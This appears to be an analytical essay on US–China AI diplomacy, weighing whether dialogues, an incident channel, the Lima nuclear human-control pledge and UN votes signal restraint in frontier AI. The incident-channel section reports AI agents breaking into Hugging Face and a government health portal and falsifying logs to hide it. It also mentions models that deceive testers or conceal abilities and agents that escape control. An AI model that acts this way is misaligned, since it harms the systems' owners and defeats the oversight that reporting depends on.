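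Cancelling a meeting punishes the other side only if it wanted to meet. Beijing evidently believed that Washington valued the consultations, so it treated its own attendance as a concession it could withdraw. On that view, agreeing to talk is a costly signal, because a government that does so gives up the leverage it would get from staying away.

But that leverage is worth about as much to a China that wants mutual limits on nuclear weapons as to one that wants to build freely, since either could have suspended the consultations to protest about Taiwan. A China that wanted limits would also have lost talks it valued for their own sake, so it might have been slower to suspend them. The suspension is therefore mild evidence that China preferred to build freely, but there is another possible explanation. According to Kuramitsu, the Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by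 2030, against roughly 3,800 in the American arsenal at the time. A state with a smaller, growing arsenal has reason to avoid talks that might fix the current ratio, even if it would welcome limits later.

The suspension is even weaker evidence about AI, because the ministry's complaint concerned Taiwan, the talks it put off concerned nuclear weapons, and the AI dialogue had no scheduled round to cancel. But the way Beijing uses talks does carry over. When it agrees to discuss AI, it may be doing so in exchange for something else it wants from Washington, such as lower tariffs. In that case, an observer learns mainly that Beijing thought the trade worthwhile.

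### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

The Trump administration reached its first accord with China on AI at the Beijing summit in May 2026, when the presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. TAG24 reported that Bessent had described the plan to CNBC as a "protocol", meant particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Both types would want that, since even a government trying to lead the world in AI has no interest in sharing its best models with criminals or terrorists.

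A strict protocol might still have required a real sacrifice from China, because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. Restricting this would limit who can use the models but not how capable they become. No such text appeared. When Xi was about to visit Washington in September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing.

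Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. He may well be right, but separate meetings would also make the AI talks less revealing, since neither government would have to discuss a subject on which it stood to lose much.

AI next came up on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for trade negotiations in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the state news agency's account, which has one sentence on AI and is otherwise about trade. Four days later, a spokesman for the Chinese commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it took place under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

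The Washington summit ended on 25 September, and the next day both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their accounts differ in more than the name of the talks:

| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November meeting | The inaugural talks | The next round, after a first one in September |
| Setting | A new dialogue set up at Trump's direction | The existing trade consultations |
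| Wider purpose | To guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings | To contribute to global governance of AI, led by the UN |

If the November meeting was to be the first, cancelling it would mean that the dialogue had never started. By the Chinese count, one round had already taken place, so a cancellation would only interrupt the series. The setting also matters, because talks that belong to a trade negotiation are easy to bargain away, and either side can postpone them over tariffs. The American arrangement isn't so different in practice, because Bessent leads on both trade and AI. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, describes him as the lead American official on relations with China and says that he and He Lifeng created the dialogue.

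On 28 September, a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was changing its position on AI. The journalist said that China had long favoured a broad approach with ethical rules and UN involvement, while Washington preferred a narrower one confined to AI safety and warnings between particular parties, and that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel and was willing to keep talking to the United States. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quoted him on the value of the bilateral talks. Guo didn't have to choose between the two approaches, because joining the dialogue had not required China to give anything up.

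Trump had been blunter before the summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that he said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too. His government announced the dialogue two days later. Trump may have been lowering expectations or bargaining, so his words are weak evidence of what he wanted, but they show that a president could publicly rule out new limits and agree to the dialogue in the same week without seeming to contradict himself.

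CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cited analysts who valued the summit's new working groups because the groups could stop disputes from escalating. Two governments that both want to lead in AI would have good reason to set them up.

### Bessent's speech and the guardrails

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems", and said the countries should have no illusions about their differences as they competed for supremacy in AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said in the same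 speech that the two powers should show how competition can coexist with responsible leadership.

Exchanging testing methods would be a little more demanding than the Geneva agenda. A government that explains how it tests models for dangerous abilities may also reveal which abilities it has found. But it can choose which methods to share, and it benefits if its rival's models are less likely to malfunction. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared requirement could delay a release, so agreeing to one would come closer to frontier restraint than exchanging testing methods would.

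Nine days after the speech, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that "we didn't get into the definition". The article converts dollar figures into yen and may have been translated, so the substance of these quotations is more certain than their exact wording. KJZZ reported that when Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the next day, he said the trouble with super intelligence is that "it may be too super".

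Global Times (2026) carried the state news agency's account of the meeting, which reports Xi's call for closer coordination on AI safety risks but doesn't mention guardrails. Trump spoke out against strong regulation of AI on the same day, according to BigGo Finance.

Either type of president can endorse "minimum guardrails", because the phrase could mean a cap on the computing power used in training or a promise to telephone if something goes wrong. Until somebody defines it, a lead-seeking president loses nothing by announcing it and can later say he meant the weaker version. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might want to begin with something relatively easy.

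### Did the November round take place?

Press reports had suggested that the talks would take place around the Shenzhen summit of 18–19 November. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in the city in November to discuss AI risks, including agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the formal round of talks apparently was not held at the same time. On 24 November, Caixin still described the round only as scheduled for that month.

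In Taiwan, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave a more specific date, reporting that the two sides had confirmed a round for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultations. Their teams had discussed the agenda and participants in person and online, which is much more preparation than a purely symbolic meeting would need. So far, there seems to be no public confirmation that the round took place. Even if it did, it would add little to the agreement to hold talks without an account of what the delegations said.

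### What the incident channel lacks

The incident channel sounds more substantial than a dialogue because each government would be expected to tell the other when its own AI goes badly wrong, but nobody has yet published rules for this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify the threshold for an alert, who would staff the channel, or what would follow an alert.

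Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested how the channel might work. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, thought a likely trigger for its use was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Triolo expected the channel to need technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions.

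He also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. In the United States, no federal law or regulation expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, an opinion article by 李 and 赫德林 in Singapore's *Lianhe Zaobao*. Some states have passed reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September commits them to identify and fix safety problems, but sets no deadline and doesn't require them to notify a regulator. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing a reporting mechanism but can't enforce one itself.

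Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules might cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, but probably not a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory. 李 and 赫德林 argue that the leading AI companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need.

A government currently gives up almost nothing by joining the channel. If it never sends an alert, it breaks no published rule, and it can truthfully say that no company told it about an incident. Having a line also doesn't oblige anyone to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined.

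### Would reporting an incident be a costly signal?

Using the channel could harm a government much more than joining it. A government that reports a failure admits that its companies lost control of something, and may show its rival how capable their systems are. It is unclear whether this would do more harm to a government that seeks a lead than to one that prefers restraint.

There is some reason to think so. A restraint-preferring government wants its rival to take the dangers seriously, so frightening the rival with an honest account of an accident partly serves its purpose. A lead-seeking government wants to protect its technical secrets and would rather not supply arguments for slowing down. Suppose, with made-up numbers again, that reporting an incident costs a restraint-preferring government 1 and a lead-seeking government 3, after counting any benefit from warning the rival. A government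 that keeps quiet loses 5 in trust if the rival finds out. It will report when 5 times the chance of discovery is more than the cost of reporting:

| Chance that the rival finds out anyway | Restraint-preferring government | Lead-seeking government | What a report would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20% | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Nobody reports |
| 20% to 60% | Reports | Keeps quiet | The type |
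| Over 60% | Reports | Reports | Nothing |

A report is informative only if the rival might well have missed the incident. This is a problem for most of the triggers the specialists proposed, because the victim would notice them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. A late American warning to Australia about that breach would have revealed nothing about American preferences. However, the Hugging Face agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so even attacks on outside systems may sometimes go unnoticed long enough to give a government a real choice about whether to report them.

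Soviet officials acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, when Swedish instruments had already detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the best-known international rule on reporting accidents, a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that might spread dangerous amounts of radiation across borders. Unlike the AI channel so far, the convention defines which accidents states must report and obliges them to do so. But it mainly covers accidents that neighbouring countries would eventually detect themselves, so complying also reveals little about a state's attitude to nuclear weapons or nuclear power.

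A lower threshold would make reports more revealing. If the governments agreed to report near misses inside laboratories, such as a model caught concealing its abilities during testing, a government seeking a lead would often be tempted to keep quiet. Each side would also find it much harder to check whether the other was complying. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, and reports of near misses would contain a lot of it.

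The assumption that costs differ by type could also be wrong. A government that prefers restraint but distrusts its rival may fear that an admission will reveal weaknesses in its systems. The two countries also differ in ways unrelated to type. American companies and newspapers already make many failures public, so Washington would often be reporting what Beijing could already read. The Chinese government controls its press much more tightly, so an admission to a rival would be a larger step for it, even if it preferred restraint. An unprompted Chinese report of a hidden accident would therefore be more informative than an American one, while Chinese silence would be weaker evidence of bad intentions than American silence about an equally well-hidden accident.

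People outside the two governments may never see the alerts that officials exchange. If the alerts are confidential, only the recipient learns whether the sender was candid. When the channel is quiet, outsiders cannot tell whether there were no incidents or one side was hiding them.

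## The pledge to keep nuclear decisions under human control

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they went beyond agreeing to talk and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But agreeing to this rule is evidence of restraint only if a government might otherwise have handed the decision to a machine.

### Depth

In the early 1990s, several scholars observed that states nearly always keep their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. They concluded that treaties work mainly through persuasion and practical help, with little need for enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argued instead that compliance is high because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. These treaties lack *depth*, which is how much an agreement changes what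 a state would have done without it.

Suppose a state plans to build 500 missiles. A treaty that caps it at 600 has no depth because it requires no change, so the state will comply without inspectors. A cap of 300 makes it give up 200 missiles, which gives it a reason to cheat. In one model of states lowering their trade barriers, deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so the states need heavier punishments to maintain the agreement.

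The same agreement can be deep for one state and shallow for another. The cap of 600 missiles changes nothing for a state that planned 500, but a state that planned 1,000 has to give up 400. If observers don't know the plan and inspectors would catch a breach, a signature is reassuring, because a state that planned 1,000 would probably have refused. So a shallow agreement can still be informative if it would have been deep for the kind of government that worried observers. For the Lima pledge, that is a government that wants to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

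Observers cannot see what a state would have done without an agreement, but they can look at what it had already promised and how it responds when asked to go further.

### What the two governments published

The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry used the same wording for the core of the pledge, which was to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The ministry published two texts within about three and a half hours. The main readout was *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A spokesperson then added detail in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which lists the pledge among the meeting's "common understandings".

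| Text | Words before the pledge | Need to address AI risks | Need for care with military AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House readout | "affirmed the need" | Included | Included |
| Chinese main readout | "stressed the need" | Left out | Left out |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview | "affirmed the need" | Included | Included |

The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" probably means little, since the ministry used both. The matching core wording suggests that officials negotiated the sentence beforehand. When a reporter put this to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, he didn't dispute it, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The Lima pledge is unusually well documented, since most of the other accords rest on one government's account of what the other agreed to.

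The pledge doesn't mention AI, though both governments put it in a paragraph about AI and Sullivan presented it as a step on AI safety. Taken literally, it would also forbid an automatic trigger that uses no AI.

### What "the decision to use" leaves out

*NC3*, or nuclear command, control and communications, is the set of systems a state uses to detect an attack and to order and carry out a nuclear launch. Satellites and radars scan for missiles, and officers use computers to help judge whether a warning is real. Advisers then brief the leader and present the options. If the leader decides to launch, the order goes to the crews who fire the weapons. The Lima pledge covers only the leader's decision.

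The other steps matter because a leader has little time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president who wants to respond before it lands may have ten minutes or less to decide. He can't check the evidence himself in that time. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that no satellite or radar had detected a launch. If an AI system made a similar mistake today and a president believed it, he could start a nuclear war without breaking the Lima pledge.

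France and Britain have a broader pledge. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes them as promising human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" covers early warning and advice, and "executing" covers what happens after the leader has decided.

| Step | Does the Lima pledge cover it? | Does the French–British formula cover it? |
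| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting and assessing an attack | No | Yes, where critical |
| Advising the leader and presenting options | No | Yes, where critical |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Sending the order, targeting and launch | No | Yes, where critical |

American and Chinese strategists are interested in using AI in the steps that the Lima pledge omits. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an article from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. She found that strategists in both countries want better early warning, AI support for command decisions and improved targeting. Some Chinese experts have warned against trusting such systems too much.

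The pledge doesn't define "human control." A leader who has a few minutes to think and approves whatever the computer recommends has formally made the decision. Most people would probably want more human control than that, but neither government promised it. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether either government was keeping the pledge, because states hide how their nuclear command systems work.

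### What Washington had already promised

The Lima pledge required no change in US policy, because the United States had already made two broader commitments. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, the United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

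American officials had also been asking Beijing to make such a statement. In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise. Because the United States already followed this rule, it gave up nothing when China agreed to it.

When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan replied that nobody had been about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the long-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in these areas.

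A posture review describes only one administration's policy. Asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement with Xi, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not". Congress did more to bind Trump. The defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed five weeks after Lima, made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A president can ignore a readout more easily than a statute, though Beijing can enforce neither.

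### What China's agreement revealed

The pledge was new for China. Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China had argued that weapons should stay under human control, but it had not joined the United States in applying that principle to nuclear launches.

Chinese officials seem to have needed persuading. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited earlier reports that the United States had been pressing a reluctant China to agree, and suggested that this reluctance might explain why the pledge appeared at the very end of the main Chinese readout. Before the Woodside summit, the South China Morning Post had reported that the two presidents were about to announce a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but they did not. In September 2024, China declined to endorse a document on military AI at a conference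 in Seoul. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether the Chinese position had since changed, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

When a government refuses to make a statement for a year and then makes it, observers learn more than if it had agreed at once. The reversal suggests that accepting had disadvantages or refusing had benefits, and that this balance later changed. Four months before Lima, Beijing had suspended arms control consultations with Washington in a dispute over Taiwan, so agreeing to any statement about nuclear weapons was a small departure from its recent conduct.

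Chinese nuclear planning is also more secret than American planning, so outsiders had more to learn from China's pledge. Since 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A state that intends to absorb an attack and then retaliate has little need for a machine that can launch within minutes. But according to the Pentagon, China is building the warning systems and alert forces it would need to launch before an attack lands, which makes automation more attractive. For observers who thought Beijing might want to automate a launch, the pledge to keep humans in control was a reason to consider it less likely.

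There are three other explanations for the change, and they limit what an observer can infer:

- Beijing may have been holding the statement back in order to trade it. Biden had two months left in office, so there was not much left to trade for, but a cooperative last meeting may also have served China's approach to Trump.
- American negotiators may have narrowed the text until China could accept it. The French–British formula would have covered early warning and decision support, where Chinese strategists hope to use AI, and the Lima wording did not.
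- China may have refused the Seoul document for reasons that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, since the text was about military AI in general.

If American negotiators narrowed the text, the pledge is still some evidence that China doesn't intend to automate the decision to launch. It would also suggest that China wants to keep its options open on everything around that decision. If Beijing agreed to the pledge as part of a trade, observers learned about its diplomacy with Washington. None of these explanations depends on China's attitude toward limiting its most advanced AI.

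### Resolution 80/23

A year after Lima, both governments had a chance to go further at the UN General Assembly. Mexico drafted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems and introduced it with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025.

In the preamble, the UN General Assembly took note of the Lima affirmation and urged other states to make similar declarations. It then demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, which goes well beyond the decision to use a weapon. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states without such doctrines to publish ones affirming that AI will not autonomously initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons, and to explain voluntarily how they put this into practice, as far as national security allows.

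The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

China was not among them. The fullest record of its position comes from 31 October, when the First Committee, in which all member states discuss disarmament, voted on the draft. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) has three recorded votes on it:

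| What states voted on | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preamble paragraph on technical failings of AI | 94 | 8 | 47 | Against | Abstained |
| Putting the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda | 101 | 7 | 43 | Against | Abstained |
| The whole text | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against | Abstained |

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six voted against the text as a whole, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The states in favour mostly gave up nothing, since they have no nuclear weapons.

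### Reading the "no" and the abstention

Washington voted against a text that welcomed its own pledge. This looks like bad faith, but the record doesn't show which states would have opposed the demand for human control alone. States can request separate votes on particular paragraphs, and there was none on that demand.

Britain and France also voted no, which is the strongest evidence for an innocent reading. Both publicly hold to a formula on human control that is broader than the Lima pledge and that the resolution quoted. India, which abstained, is a similar case. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported that an Indian delegate told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons. An observer therefore shouldn't conclude from a no vote or an abstention that a government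 opposes human control.

The resolution's disarmament language may have annoyed American diplomats, but I doubt it was enough to decide their vote. The resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and Mexico and its five partners all belong to the treaty that bans them. Zimbabwe (2025), which voted in favour, stressed that its support was not a licence to use nuclear weapons in the meantime. But the United States had accepted nearly the same sentence about total elimination at Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences in 2000 and 2010. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement with Britain and the United States on that day's nuclear votes, the three governments said they shared the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

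An objection to the forum fits the record better. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) covers the nuclear resolutions but doesn't discuss this one. In it, the delegation asked sponsors of annual resolutions to submit them every two or three years instead, and complained about the cost of a proposed group of experts on disarmament verification. Voting against a place on the next year's agenda is consistent with both complaints. The delegation added that disarmament did not lack "conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia for failing to engage in serious arms control. It apparently did not expect a joint statement like Lima's to bring China into arms control talks.

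Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, linked the American opposition to Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. The American explanation he quoted, which warned against centralised global control of AI, was about a broader resolution on military AI that the committee adopted in the same session. The same concern may well have influenced the nuclear vote. If so, the vote is better evidence of Washington's dislike of UN oversight than of its plans for nuclear command.

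A less innocent explanation is the scope of the demand. A government that wants to use AI in early warning has reason to be wary of a resolution that puts all of NC3 under human "control and oversight", even if it never intends to let a machine order a launch. Both Washington and Beijing could have had this concern. Publishing doctrine, as the resolution requested, would have been a bigger step for China, since the United States had already done so in 2022. By abstaining, Beijing avoided both a new obligation and an awkward vote against a text that included praise for its own pledge.

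China explained its vote to the committee, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors UN meetings. China's explanation attracted less attention than the American and Russian opposition. Other abstainers had reasons that had little to do with NC3. Japan, for example, said it had considered the balance between the opportunities and risks of AI, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

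I think the votes barely change the probability that either government wants humans to decide on a launch. They are better evidence of how far each government's commitment goes. The Assembly asked the two governments to extend the Lima pledge to the rest of the system, and neither voted in favor. The subject was on the Assembly's agenda again in 2026, but there seems to be no public record of a new vote so far. The plenary usually votes on First Committee texts in December.

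### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent announced a wider understanding after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It extends to military decisions in general, but Bessent described it in several ways during one television interview, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions";
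- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These versions would place very different requirements on an army. Under the widest, a human would have to be involved whenever a drone picked a target. Under the narrowest, a general could approve an offensive and then leave the drones to choose the targets. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, since a person can be involved in a decision without being able to stop it.

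The narrowest version probably has no depth. It is hard to imagine either government letting software start a war without consulting anybody, and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The widest version could be quite deep, because armies that rely on swarms of cheap drones or fight where the enemy jams radio signals have strong reasons to let weapons act alone.

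The Chinese account doesn't show which version Xi accepted, because his general call for AI to remain under human control doesn't specifically address military operations. After Lima, observers could compare the wording both governments published, but the evidence that Xi agreed to anything in Shenzhen is a minister's recollection.

American conduct that week suggests a narrow reading of the understanding. A UN conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November, the day after the interview, with a promise of more talks within two years. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), about 100 countries had backed regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Opposing those rules is compatible with the understanding if it covers only the launch of major operations,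 but much harder to reconcile with a rule that humans must be involved in every military decision.

Washington and Beijing have both avoided firmer texts on military AI elsewhere. At a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, both declined to join a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Chinese diplomats used the summit to promote their own idea of "human-centered" military AI. Beijing gives up little by endorsing human control as a principle while declining a text that other governments wrote.

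### Cost and relevance

So far, the main weakness of these pledges is that they demand so little, but an observer would have learned almost nothing about frontier restraint even from a very demanding Lima pledge. If China and the United States had each let the other's engineers inspect its nuclear command systems to confirm that no AI could order a launch, they would have exposed some of their most sensitive secrets, which would be a costly signal by any standard. But a lead-seeking government wants its nuclear weapons under human control just as much as a restraint-preferring one does.

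A leader gains nothing from weapons that might fire without his permission. An accidental launch could lead to his own country's destruction, and giving a machine the power to launch would reduce his own power. During the 1960s, the United States tightened control over its nuclear weapons while competing to expand its arsenal. It fitted coded locks to many of the weapons so that troops could not use them without authorisation, and its stockpile grew to more than 31,000 warheads, the largest it ever had.

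A signal therefore needs *relevance* as well as cost, meaning that its cost has to differ between the types that the observer is trying to tell apart. Go back to the example of 1,000 governments, of which 300 prefer frontier restraint and 700 seek the lead. Suppose that 80% of each group want humans to control nuclear launches. Now offer them all a demanding pledge that 90% of the governments that want human control would make, but only 10% of the others. This gives:

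| | Restraint-preferring | Lead-seeking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Want human control and make the pledge | 216 | 504 | 720 |
| Don't want human control but make the pledge | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| All that make the pledge | 222 | 518 | 740 |

Of the 740 governments that make the pledge, 720 want human control, so the pledge raises an observer's estimate that a government wants it from 80% to 97%. But 222 of the 740, or 30%, prefer frontier restraint, which is the same as the observer's estimate before the pledge, so the pledge provides no evidence about that preference.

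I think it's plausible that the two attitudes go together, since a government that fears losing control of AI in general may be both more worried about AI in nuclear command and more willing to slow AI development. But the effect is small when nearly every government already wants human control. If 90% of the governments that prefer restraint wanted it, instead of 80%, 246 of them would make the pledge, and the observer's estimate of the probability that a pledging government prefers frontier restraint would rise from 30% to 32%.

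A limit on military AI might also make frontier restraint easier, whatever it reveals about either government. Part of the value of leading in AI is military, so a strict limit on military use would make the lead less valuable. In the earlier example, a government that preferred restraint and valued its lead at 8 needed to be more than 60% confident that its rival would hold back. If the limit reduced that value to 7, the threshold would fall to 50%.

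The Lima pledge is far too narrow to have this effect. A government whose companies build the best models can still use them in intelligence, logistics, cyber operations and the wider economy while keeping a human in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

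## Co-sponsoring each other's UN resolutions

In 2024, the United States and China co-sponsored each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI. China co-sponsored the American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), in March. The United States had co-sponsored the Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), by 1 July. These shared texts are better evidence of agreement than the Lima pledge, which rests on each government's own account of one conversation. However, they are evidence about restraint in frontier AI development only if a government seeking the lead would have refused to co-sponsor them.

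### How the Assembly adopts a text without voting

Any member state can write a draft resolution. Its diplomats circulate the text, negotiate the wording in informal meetings, and submit it with a list of sponsors. Other states can join the list until the General Assembly acts on the draft. Sponsors take on no duty, and the number of sponsors doesn't affect whether the resolution passes.

The Assembly's president asks whether members wish to adopt a draft, and it passes without a vote if no delegation requests one. Both AI resolutions passed this way. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) called the July adoption unanimous, and China Daily (2024) wrote of over 140 countries "saying yes", but there was no vote, and the 140 were the resolution's sponsors.

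Letting a resolution pass without a vote is weaker evidence of a government's support than voting for it. The government may think the text is harmless, or it may not want to be the only objector. It can also join the consensus but reject part of what was agreed. In 2025 the United States did this with a resolution on a cybersecurity working group, repeating its "strong disassociation" from five paragraphs of the group's report.

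Any delegation can force a vote on a UN resolution, so a sponsor who wants to avoid one has to remove anything that any of the 193 member governments would contest. In the 2025 session of the First Committee, delegations requested recorded votes on 49 of the 63 texts, according to the United Nations. So if Russia, Iran and North Korea all let a resolution on AI pass without a vote, it probably asks very little of anyone. Governments of every type can support such a resolution, so their support doesn't show which type they are.

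### Who sponsored what

Press reports give between 110 and 123 sponsors for the American text, probably because delegations kept adding their names until the last day. UN records show 123. The draft of 11 March listed 55 states, including the United States, and the UN later recorded 71 sponsors, but three of these (Djibouti, North Macedonia and Sierra Leone) were already on the draft. The Chinese text had 143 sponsors. The UN General Assembly lists 28 states on the draft of 25 June and 117 later ones, but Equatorial Guinea and Gabon appear on both lists.

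| | American resolution (78/265) | Chinese resolution (78/311) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of adoption | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Sponsors on the draft | 55 | 28 |
| Later sponsors, without repeats | 68, including China | 115, including the United States |
| Total sponsors | 123 | 143 |
| Military AI | Left out | Left out |
| Limits on developing AI | None | None |

Of the states that sponsored either resolution, 104 sponsored both, 19 only the American one and 39 only the Chinese one. Sponsoring both is weak evidence that a government would limit its own frontier AI, since most of the 104 have none to limit and a few, such as the United Arab Emirates, are spending heavily to acquire some.

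The absences from the sponsor lists are more informative than the names on them, as with the cheap pledge that nearly all of the 1,000 imaginary governments signed. In mid-2024, eleven UN members had diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing. Five of them, including Paraguay, sponsored the American text, and none sponsored the Chinese one. India and the Philippines, which both have territorial disputes with China, also sponsored only the American text. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela sponsored only the Chinese text. These governments were apparently choosing between Washington and Beijing, since nothing in either text would explain why Paraguay sponsored one and Russia the other.

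The United States and China both departed from that pattern by co-sponsoring each other's resolutions. This shows that in the spring of 2024, as they prepared for the Geneva talks and then assessed them, each was willing to do the other a public courtesy.

### What the texts ask for

The American resolution is about using AI for the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as poverty, health and education. The Assembly calls on members to help developing countries by widening access to digital infrastructure, increasing research funding and providing training. In a longer list of requests, mostly about safeguards and national rules, it encourages governments to promote testing for risks before developers deploy a system, ways for users and outsiders to report faults and incidents, and labels that identify AI-generated content.

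The resolution's most demanding paragraph is about human rights. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights. That would be a real limit on how governments and companies use AI, but it would not restrict the capability of the models a company trains. The resolution does not cap computing power, pause development or provide for inspections.

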